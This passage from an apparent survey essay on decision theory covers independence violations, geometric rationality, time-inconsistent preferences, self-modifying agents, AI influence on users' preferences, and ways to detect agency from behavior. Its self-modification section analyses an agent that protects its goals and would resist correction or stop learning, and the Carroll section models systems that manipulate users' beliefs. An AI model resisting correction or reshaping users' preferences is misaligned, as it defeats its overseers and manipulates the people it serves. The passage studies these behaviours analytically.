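Critics also object that people who violate independence may refuse free information. Suppose the orange prize is $1 million, and a sophisticated chooser who uses the squared rule can either commit to an option at 8:55 or wait to see the ball. Committing to the million is worth 1. If they wait, they will gamble after a white ball, and at 8:55 that plan is worth only 0.9901. So they would pay to avoid seeing the ball before choosing. An expected-utility maximizer would never pay to avoid information that it could ignore.

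Machina's agent can also ignore the information. It sees the white ball and takes the million, as it would have done without looking. But the mother has a good reason to avoid some information. If she learns how the coin landed before deciding which child has heads, she can no longer use that toss to give both a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson agree with Siniscalchi that she doesn't dislike information as such, because she avoids it only when it would interfere with her aim.

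As with the traveler's cities, we could keep expected utility theory by describing the outcomes in more detail, though the theory would then rule out fewer patterns of choice. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may feel worse than just getting nothing, so the two outcomes could have different utilities.

We can test this description by changing the example. Suppose the money goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns the result. They can't be disappointed, so if they still choose A and D, disappointment doesn't explain the pattern.

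Gustafsson limits such descriptions by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Whether the mother has a utility function then depends on whether it can be rational to care how a child got the treat. The axioms don't settle that question, so they can't by themselves show that her preferences are defective.

### Fairness between the parts of an agent

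*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) applies the idea of fairness within a single agent. It proposes using geometric averages, which multiply numbers together and take a root. The arithmetic average of 50 and 200 is 125, and their geometric average is √(50 · 200) = 100. A very low number reduces the geometric average much more than the arithmetic one, and a zero makes the geometric average zero.

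A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and with its own weight. We calculate the expected utility of a lottery for each function in the ordinary way, then combine the results:

V(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ · EU₂(L)^w₂ · … · EUₙ(L)^wₙ,

where the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the mother gives equal weight to two functions, one for each child, with a value of 1 if that child gets the treat and 0 otherwise. Giving it to Abigail has a geometric average of √(1 · 0) = 0. A coin toss gives both children an expected utility of 0.5, so its geometric average is also 0.5. The arithmetic average is 0.5 in every case, which is why it can't explain her preference for the toss.

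Maximizing a geometric average can be consistent with independence. In Kelly betting, a gambler maximizes the geometric average of their possible wealth, which is the same as maximizing expected utility with the logarithm of wealth as the utility function. Garrabrant's agent violates independence because it averages arithmetically over what might happen and geometrically over its own parts.

Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, and they will move there if he does. Suppose California is worth 0.2 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the other values are as follows:

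| | Alice | Bob | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

If the couple rank their options by geometric average, they prefer Boston to Atlanta when California is impossible, but prefer Atlanta as their second choice when California has an 80% chance. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their preference, which violates independence. Boston has the higher arithmetic average in both cases.

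If Bob doesn't get the job, someone might offer to move the couple from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They refuse, because Bob has already had a large chance of getting what he wanted most. Like Machina's mother, they follow the plan that was fair before they knew the result. Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for one person to treat their own competing preferences the same way. An agent like this can rank any two options, whereas a committee whose members have vetoes often can't.

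The geometric average, unlike a sum of utilities, gives the same ranking if we multiply all of Bob's numbers by ten. But the ranking depends on where we set the zero of each scale. If we add 1 to all of Alice's utilities, her preferences don't change, but the plan with Boston now scores 1.07 and the plan with Atlanta only 1.04.

Each part of the agent therefore needs a meaningful zero point for its utility. Nash bargaining, one of the methods that Garrabrant groups under geometric rationality, sets the zero at what each side would get if negotiations failed. Alice and Bob could say what they would do if they separated, but it is much less clear what separation would mean for the parts of one mind.

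The example also depends on Alice and Bob being unable to compensate each other. If Bob could easily compensate Alice for moving to Boston, both might prefer Boston to Atlanta. Geometric rationality is therefore most plausible when the parts of an agent want things they can't trade.

### Unknown chances and relearning

Independence also fails when people dislike not knowing the chances. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer "black or green" to "red or green". A system that judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning has the same preferences, because that chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, but 2/3 for "black or green" and 1/3 for "red or green".

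Suppose the system learns that the ball isn't green before it chooses between red and black. The chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. The system compares the lowest chances and chooses red, even if green would have won and it had planned to bet on black. Bradley and Stefánsson consider the change reasonable, because the system now faces different uncertainty and sticking to the plan would mean ignoring what it has learned. Machina's approach supports sticking to the plan, because when green also wins, planning to bet on black gives an overall 2/3 chance of winning, whatever the proportion of black to green balls.

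*The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) shows that a system can also abandon its plan because it has recalculated how uncertain it should be. In the paper's example, there are two possible states, high and low, and the system initially puts the probability of high anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. It then sees a signal that is four times as likely in the high state. Updating every probability in the range by Bayes' rule gives a new range from about 0.63 to 0.90. The system might instead build a new range, from 0.7 to 0.9, around its updated best estimate of 0.8.

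Now suppose the system can take a safe payoff of 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 in the high state and loses 1 in the low state. The bet's lowest expected value is 0.26 under the updated range and 0.40 under the rebuilt one. The system would therefore have planned to take the safe payoff, but after rebuilding its range it takes the bet. Under the updated range, this choice loses about 0.04. Yanç calls such losses the "price of relearning".

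The two ranges differ because Bayes' rule moves the range without narrowing it in terms of odds. The highest odds of the high state are 5.4 times the lowest both before and after the update, but only 3.9 times the lowest in the rebuilt range. Yanç proves that, if evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can point in any direction, a continuous rule for rebuilding the range can't both always match Bayesian updating and narrow a genuine range to a single probability between 0 and 1. A system that narrows its uncertainty in this way may therefore need to remember its earlier ranges as well as its current one, because the earlier ranges determined which plans it made and how it judged them.

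## What if the goals themselves change?

The mother who refuses a second coin toss takes the first one into account, but she wants the same thing before and after it. Petersen's results about uncertainty and Gustafsson's money pumps also assume stable preferences. If a system's goals change, a utility function can fit it only while those goals last. However, a system can choose differently over time without changing its goals, and an outside observer can easily confuse the two cases.

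### Four reasons to choose differently

Suppose someone chooses lemon sorbet over chocolate ice cream on Monday, and chocolate over lemon on Friday. There are at least four possible explanations:

- New information: they thought the sorbet had less sugar, and have since read the label.
- Changed circumstances: they enjoy something sharp at the start of the week and something rich at the end.
- Predictable reversal: every Monday they resolve to eat sorbet on Friday because it is healthier, and every Friday they give in.
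- Changed goals: they no longer care about eating healthily.

An agent's choices can change with new information or circumstances while its utility function stays the same. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) compares the effect of circumstances to an exchange rate. If £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday, someone who prefers the pounds on Monday and the dollars on Friday wants purchasing power on both days. Similarly, the person who likes sharp and rich flavors on different days always wants to enjoy their dessert, so we only have to include the date in the outcome to describe their preferences with a single utility function.

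An observer can tell the cases apart by asking the person on Monday to place an order for Friday delivery. If only circumstances change, the person orders chocolate. If they order sorbet but switch when they see the label, new information explains the switch. The following Monday, a person with the weekly reversal orders sorbet again, while one whose goals have changed orders chocolate.

In practice, the cases are hard to separate. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that methods for learning people's preferences from feedback also pick up their beliefs, moods and appetites. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and such a method could misclassify this as a change in what they value.

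### When a preference reverses on schedule

Suppose a person values a sum of money at its amount divided by (1 + the delay in days). They can have 50 on a certain day or 80 three days later:

| When they compare | Value of 50 | Value of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before | 50/11 = 4.5 | 80/14 = 5.7 |
| Four days before | 50/5 = 10 | 80/8 = 10 |
| On the day | 50/1 = 50 | 80/4 = 20 |

The person plans to wait for the 80 but then takes the 50. They have learned nothing new and use the same formula every time, and only the delays have changed.

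The economist Strotz (1956) worked out when this can happen in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He considered a person who weights future pleasures by how far away they are and keeps reconsidering their plan. That person will always stick to the plan only if the weight has the form kᵗ, where t is the delay and k is a constant. The relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they approach. If k is 0.9 per day, a pleasure of 80 that comes three days after a pleasure of 50 is worth about 58 on the day the 50 is available, so the person prefers the 80. Ten days earlier, both values are smaller by the same factor, so the person prefers the 80 then too.

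Weights that depend on the calendar date don't cause this problem. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on September 26. If he looks forward to it because that day is his birthday, its weight doesn't change as the date approaches. If its weight depends on how soon he will drink it, the weight probably rises. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* notes that Strotz didn't propose a particular formula for this effect. He did describe three ways of responding to it.

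A naive chooser makes the plan that seems best now and revises it later, without noticing the pattern. Strotz calls this person a spendthrift. Ten days ahead, the naive chooser would accept a dealer's offer to swap the 50 for the later 80. When the day comes, the claim to 80 is worth only 20 to them, so the dealer can buy it back for 21, leaving them with 21 instead of 50.

Someone who foresees the reversal may bind themselves in advance. Ten days ahead, the person would prefer 64 three days after the chosen day to 50 on that day, so they would give up as much as 16 of the 80 to make sure they wait. Strotz thought this explained why people join Christmas savings clubs that pay little interest. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He suggested that people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about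 the future and want to keep their options open.

If binding is impossible, the planner is left with sophisticated choice, which Strotz calls consistent planning. They expect to take the 50 and don't count on the 80. If they foresee both the dealer's offers, they refuse the first, because accepting it would leave them with 21. But if they knew they couldn't sell the claim back, they would accept the exchange to bind themselves.

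*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines people whose tastes change but who never revise their original plan. It calls their preferences "effectively consistent" and finds that this consistency can make them less vulnerable to Dutch books.

### Successive selves as players in a game

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person to a family of brothers in which the oldest divides each year's income from an estate. Each year the oldest dies and the next oldest takes charge. The oldest might set up a trust that his brothers can't revoke, or give extra to his favorites while he still can.

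Later work treats these successive selves as players in a game. The usual solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no self has a reason to abandon when its turn comes. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that such a policy exists under fairly general assumptions, but adds that it is not always clear an agent should follow it.

There may also be more than one equilibrium. Suppose someone benefits from going for a run today only if they will also run tomorrow. Each day's self then runs if it expects the next to run, and stays at home if it doesn't. Always running and never running are both stable, although the selves want the same things in both cases. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) finds several equilibria in a model of a government that weighs the welfare of successive generations.

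The game therefore doesn't always predict what a changing system will do, even if we know what each self wants. But it meets Wentworth's requirement that a wider account should agree with the old one where the old one worked. For example, in the investment problem from *Investment and Consumption without Commitment* (2007), the equilibrium equation becomes the standard equation for a single optimizer if the discount rate is constant.

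### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew combines the selves instead of having them compete. His main example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and police work would frustrate her. But people tend to adopt the values of their workplace, so as a police officer she would come to value conformity much more. Pettigrew gives her these utilities:

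| | Present self | Future self in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 3 | 10 |
| Conservation officer | 5 | 5 |

If her present self has weight α and her future self 1 − α, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and conservation is worth 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

Another method would judge each moment of Aneri's life only by the preferences she has at that moment. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. Aneri would have to join the police if she ended up more satisfied, however much her values changed. He also doubts that preferences about preferences can settle every case. Someone who doesn't want children may wish they did, but that wish might change too.

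The weights are open to dispute. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post on the same approach, suggests that we may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put us where we are. The utilities also need a common scale, as with John and David's pizzas. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to calculating the Earth's average temperature by combining Celsius readings from the north with Fahrenheit readings from the south.

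People who always give extra weight to their present self are exploitable, because their overall preferences will shift as that self changes. In Pettigrew's example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals. In the morning, someone pays a little for *Hamilton* when they could have had *In the Heights* for free. In the afternoon, they pay a little more to switch to *In the Heights*.

Pettigrew denies that this makes changing preferences irrational. A person who always preferred *In the Heights* would have avoided the loss. But if there had been no chance to switch in the afternoon, that person's choice would have been worse, judged by the preferences actually held that morning. There is also no neutral standpoint from which to decide which preferences do better on average.

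This is a good defense of changing one's mind, but it doesn't justify paying twice. If the person is going to see *In the Heights* anyway, both the morning self and the afternoon self would rather have kept the money. Someone who foresees the switch can take the free ticket in the morning, or pay the friend to withdraw the afternoon offer and at least see *Hamilton*. So successive selves must anticipate one another to avoid sure losses, but they don't need to share a utility function.

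### Judging a change by present goals

Some systems may be able to choose their future goals directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent that, at every step, chooses both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways for it to evaluate the future:

- A hedonistic agent judges each step by the utility function it will have afterward. It maximizes the expected value of u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …, where hₖ is the history up to step k, uₖ is its utility function at step k, and γ is a constant discount factor.
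- An ignorant agent judges everything by its present utility function but doesn't realize that changing itself will change how it acts.
- A realistic agent also judges everything by its present utility function, so it maximizes the expected value of u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, but it correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always equals 1. The hedonistic agent makes the change because no other policy can score higher. The ignorant agent doesn't care whether it makes the change, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that its modified self would stop trying to win.

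Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function in the situations it reaches. The agent may still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its calculations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion by assuming that an agent modifies itself only when this is strictly better than staying the same, an assumption the later proof doesn't need.

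The agent's goals then stay stable because of its own choices. But this holds only for a system that can predict the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals. The proof also assumes a constant discount rate. Someone with the 50-or-80 reversal who could modify themselves would do so ten days ahead, to make themselves wait. Self-modification could therefore remove predictable reversals while protecting a system's other goals from change.

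An agent that protects its goals will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If it is supposed to learn its goals gradually, it will want to stop learning and keep the ones it started with. A realistic agent can welcome a new goal only if its present goals already favor the change. Some people have goals like this. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in joking but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend who will change him.

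### When someone else can change the goals

Carroll and colleagues study AI systems that act for people and can also influence what those people want. Their model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has states of the world, actions, and a set of cognitive states θ. A cognitive state includes everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an action. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and a transition rule gives the probability that an action will lead to a given new state of the world and new θ.

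In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. His rewards for each step are:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The system should never show Bob conspiracy theories if we judge by his natural preferences, but it always should if we judge by his influenced ones. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal under every reward function he could come to have.

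Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and we judge each step by his preferences at the time. Showing him conspiracy theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. The system does best by changing him. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others:

| Rule | Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
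| Final | Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those at that step, but the system may not affect how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
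| Myopic | Those at that step, with no planning ahead | Limits what the system can do, and can still reward influence |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Planning over a shorter period prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. Converting Bob is worthwhile only if there are at least three steps. Clickbait attracts users immediately and disappoints them later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, but one that plans further ahead may not.

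Relying on initial preferences doesn't prevent influence either. Derek wants to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life. A system that follows his initial preferences persuades him to become one and keeps encouraging him, even though each further step is worth −10 by the preferences he has by then. If Bob starts as a believer, a system following the same rule keeps him a believer and draws him back if he changes his mind.

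The last rule in the table accepts a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for any θ without worsening it for another. This rule is close to Wentworth's committee, with all of a person's possible selves as members and inaction as the status quo. It rules out harm by any self's standards, but also lets a self that may never exist block a useful change.

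Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and lying on the couch with her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes until it has given her energy. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. If they are right, no rule based only on these numbers can give the right answer in both cases.

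Adding θ to the state doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision problem can match any rule for scoring histories if its state includes the whole history, but someone still has to choose the rule.

The examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues suggest using reward functions that evaluate changes from one cognitive state to another. This might distinguish the two cases if Diana wants to become someone who enjoys exercise and Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist.

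### A committee that changes

Wentworth's committee can make path-dependent choices, but its members and their utility functions never change. Some critics think this model is still too stable to describe people, who gain and lose values and care about different things in different settings. Someone may care mostly about fairness when splitting a restaurant bill and mostly about winning at cards an hour later. These critics consider such shifts a normal part of intelligence that needs no correction.

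One reply is that fairness over a bill and fairness at cards are different outcomes, so a fixed set of values can rank them differently. This reply works if the person would say at the restaurant that they want to play to win later. If they would rather go easy on their friends but always forget this once the game begins, their preferences reverse predictably.

We could also keep the members and let their weights change. Pitis's combination of work and play already does this, with weights that follow a definite rule. But this doesn't explain how someone acquires a value that none of the members had, as a new parent may.

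One could also argue that capable systems will eventually modify themselves to have fixed values. Everitt and colleagues' theorem gives this some support, but it assumes that the system starts with one utility function. If a system's values depend on its setting, the way it modifies itself may too. It might make fairness permanent if it modified itself at the restaurant, or winning if it did so at the card table. The values it kept could therefore depend on where it was when it gained the ability to modify itself.

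### What has to stay the same

If goals, weights and members can all change, something else has to make the successive stages parts of one agent. Having the same body isn't enough. A rental car has a new driver every day, and its trips don't serve any common goal. Changing by a constant rule isn't enough either, since the rental company may assign drivers by such a rule.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it reasonable for people to give more weight to future selves with whom they have stronger connections. Pettigrew adopts this idea and mentions connections such as shared memories, beliefs, character traits and values. These connections come in degrees and usually weaken with time, so a system might clearly be one agent over a week but only loosely one over fifty years.

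These connections matter for a formal account because they let one stage build on another's work. An earlier stage must be able to start projects that later stages continue, whether because they still share its goals, it has bound them, or they accept its plan. The stages should also avoid courses of action, such as paying twice for a theater ticket, that all of them consider worse than an available alternative.

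By this standard, Bales's democracy could be one agent even though its three governments rank X, Y and Z differently. Each government can pay its predecessors' debts and keep their treaties while pursuing its own policies. If each government abandoned what the previous one had started, the state would be more like the rental car.

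## Can agency be detected from behavior without assuming one fixed goal?

Governments keep records that let us check whether a new one pays its predecessor's debts, but an observer of a bacterium or an unfamiliar machine may have only its behavior to go on. Most formal work on recognizing agents from behavior starts from Dennett's intentional stance, in which calling a system an agent is justified by how well doing so predicts what the system will do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes Dennett's description of the stance as interpreting a system's behavior "by treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires.

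The alternatives are the physical stance, in which we predict behavior from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we predict it from what a system's makers built it to do. The intentional stance is useless for a falling stone, because even if we suppose that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. The intentional stance is useful for the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because a mechanical description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline, because the rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

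The stance doesn't require a single fixed goal. We can predict a friend's behavior while allowing that they might change their mind. But to turn the stance into a calculation, we have to decide which goals to consider and what behavior to expect from each, and this tends to reintroduce a utility function.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues start with a record of what a system observed and did. They compare two families of explanation. A device follows a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with occasional mistakes. If the two families are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

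P(agent | record) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability that the agent family as a whole gives to the system's actions, and D is the probability that the device family gives to them. If A is one in a thousand and D is one in a million, the odds are a thousand to one that the system is an agent.

In the ideal version, the device family contains every possible program, and longer programs count for less. One of those programs is a general planner, so any agent can also be described as a device made up of the planner and a goal. The agent description can therefore be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planner. To address this, Orseau and colleagues suggest also giving slow programs less weight, since planning takes a lot of computation.

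They tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The devices react only to the square in front of them and their own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The agents each want to reach one of the balloons. The reported probabilities imply these odds:

| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
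| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Taking the slow route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than taking the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a system following a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

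Another triangle changes its goal. It heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green one. If each agent can have only one goal, the odds favor describing the triangle as a device by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues let agents switch goals with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, the odds favor an agent by hundreds of trillions to one.

Allowing for switches does not make everything an agent, because each switch lowers the probability of the record. With four goals, a switch at step 20 divides that probability by about 84, so it improves the explanation only if the new goal makes the later steps more than about 84 times as probable. This is the clearest case of detecting agency without a fixed goal, but the observer knew the map and had a list of the four possible goals, and no observer has such a list for a bacterium.

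### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A record of what a system did does not show what it would have done in that case. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would be no different if the pipe were wider.

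The method needs experiments as well as observations. The experimenter changes one part of the situation at a time and notes which changes alter the system's rule for choosing. Suppose a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares and can go left or right. It moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise, so going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.1 = 70%. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, going right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had enough trials to learn this will go left.

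The same experiments distinguish means from ends. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. It therefore cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

By this definition, an installed thermostat is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired it to a cooling unit. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring. Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems the same way. A trained system that has stopped learning is generally not an agent, while the system together with its training process is one. AlphaGo's network by itself is therefore not an agent under this definition, although it is very natural to take the intentional stance toward it.

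Kenton and colleagues have two objections to comparing agents with devices. The first is that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behavior is too short for a goal to summarize. This objection is sound. The second is that the comparison may count the rock as an agent, since it uses only what the system actually did. This is less convincing, because "stay where you are" is about as short as a device description can be, so the comparison would probably classify the rock correctly.

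### Scoring a goal against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. They object that Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". They say the procedure can find an agent with these labels and none without them, even when the causal model is essentially the same.

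Their own method takes a causal model of the system's decisions, the information available at each decision, and some target variables that the system might care about. For a single decision, the calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function over the target variables.
2. For every level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β · EU(d)), where β measures how reliably it picks the better option.
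3. Find the β that best predicts the system's actual choices, and subtract the score of pure guessing.

With n options, the result is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d) − log(1/n)],

where π_β(d) is the probability that the policy gives to the option d that the system chose. If the system makes several decisions, their scores add up. If nobody knows its utility function, the observer tries every function of the target variables and keeps the highest score.

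Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes to the correct side 90% of the time. The best prediction is a policy that is also right 90% of the time. In bits, the score is

0.9 · log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −0.47 + 1 = 0.53.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of 0.19 for a mouse that is right 80% of the time, but they use natural logarithms. In bits, the score is 0.28.

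Now suppose a switch in the mouse's brain is on half the time, and while it is on, the mouse's goal is reversed, so the mouse avoids the cheese 90% of the time. Overall, the mouse goes toward the cheese exactly half the time. A utility function that ignores the switch predicts the same behavior whether the switch is on or off, so its best prediction is a 50% chance of going toward the cheese, and the score is zero. If the utility function can depend on the switch, the score is 0.53 again, because the mouse picks what it currently wants 90% of the time.

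By the definition, this works only if the model includes the switch both as an influence on the decision and as a target variable. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that when a system follows instructions, the instruction has to be among the target variables, or the system will look less goal-directed than it is.

A rock scores zero because it has only one option. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating scores 1 bit per decision. The rewired thermostat that makes a cold room colder gets the same score, because the score doesn't depend on whether the system achieves the goal or reliably defeats it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when the system defeats the goal.

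They tested the measure on a grid where an agent walks toward a goal along the edge of a cliff, and wind sometimes pushes it. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the score against the best utility function they could find fell from 26.1 to 2.9. They then made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to three. The optimal policy's score against the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But its score against the best utility function they could find stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and its behavior therefore also fit a utility function that rewarded only those squares.

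With a one-square goal, the score for the unknown utility function was 34.3, lower than the score for the true one. By definition it can't be lower, so the search must have missed the best function. In practice, the method therefore gives only a lower bound.

The score also depends on which states the system visits. Two policies that differ only in their first move may visit different parts of the grid and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish its true goals from goals that merely fit its behavior in its usual surroundings.

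Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without choosing a particular goal. They ask how much more likely a policy is to come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward than from choosing actions at random. In 10,000 small random environments, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, since goal-directed policies did so less often.

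Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving feedback on one random token (a word or part of a word) per text, on ten, or on all of them. A classifier could tell from the models' internal activity whether the feedback had been sparse or dense, even in models trained on a different set of problems. But sparse feedback on text is only loosely similar to having a distant goal, so the classifier may have detected only the style of training.

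### Every system has an interpretation

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume that an observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer then looks for an imaginary environment, with its own signal for success, in which this behavior gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The environment represents what the system believes, and the signal represents what it wants. If the observer finds such an environment, the system acts as if it had those beliefs and that goal.

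McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation always exists, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is equally likely whatever a system does, then every system behaves optimally, even a rock. They also prove that a system is the only optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic system, there is an environment where any departure from its behavior makes success impossible. A system that acts at random can't be the only optimal one, because the deterministic behaviors it randomly chooses between would do just as well.

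The construction resembles the utility function that rewards a system for whatever it does, with a belief added. McGregor and colleagues describe their result as a kind of "no-go theorem" for anyone who hopes that agents behave in ways that other systems don't. Orseau and colleagues partly answer this by asking which description is more probable, since an imaginary environment that lists everything a system does is no simpler than the list itself. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework provides no way to judge which interpretations are better.

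Beliefs and goals depend closely on each other. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters room X, and if it fails, it enters room Y. It can't tell which room it is in or whether it has succeeded. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring the first. If the system wants to succeed at least once, it should choose B, since A can help only if it has already succeeded. But an observer who thought the system wanted to succeed as often as possible would conclude from this choice that it believed it was in Y.

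McGregor and colleagues prove that an interpretation can remain consistent as the system learns. After each step, the observer updates the system's supposed beliefs by Bayes' rule, assuming the system has not yet succeeded.

This can fail when memory is limited. Suppose a driver has to leave the road at the second exit but can't remember whether they have already passed the first. The driver will fail by always leaving or never leaving. The best they can do is toss a coin at each exit, which gives a one in four chance of success. No interpretation that updates in the same way fits such a driver. An observer who expects consistent beliefs might therefore fail to recognize a system that is doing as well as its memory allows.

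### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency can be measured only relative to a frame, which is a set of choices that the observer makes in advance. They take four conditions of agency from earlier work and argue that each needs such a choice:

1. An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
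2. It is the source of its own actions. Whether Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent depends on which variables the observer includes.
3. It has a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, so the observer needs some principle for ruling out meaningless goals.
4. It adapts. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule never changes, and the observer has to decide which of these matters.

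Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. The argument doesn't make agency a matter of taste. Speed also depends on a frame, but people who choose the same frame measure the same speed, and physicists can convert between frames. Abel and colleagues have no comparable conversion rule for agency, but they suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains the most.

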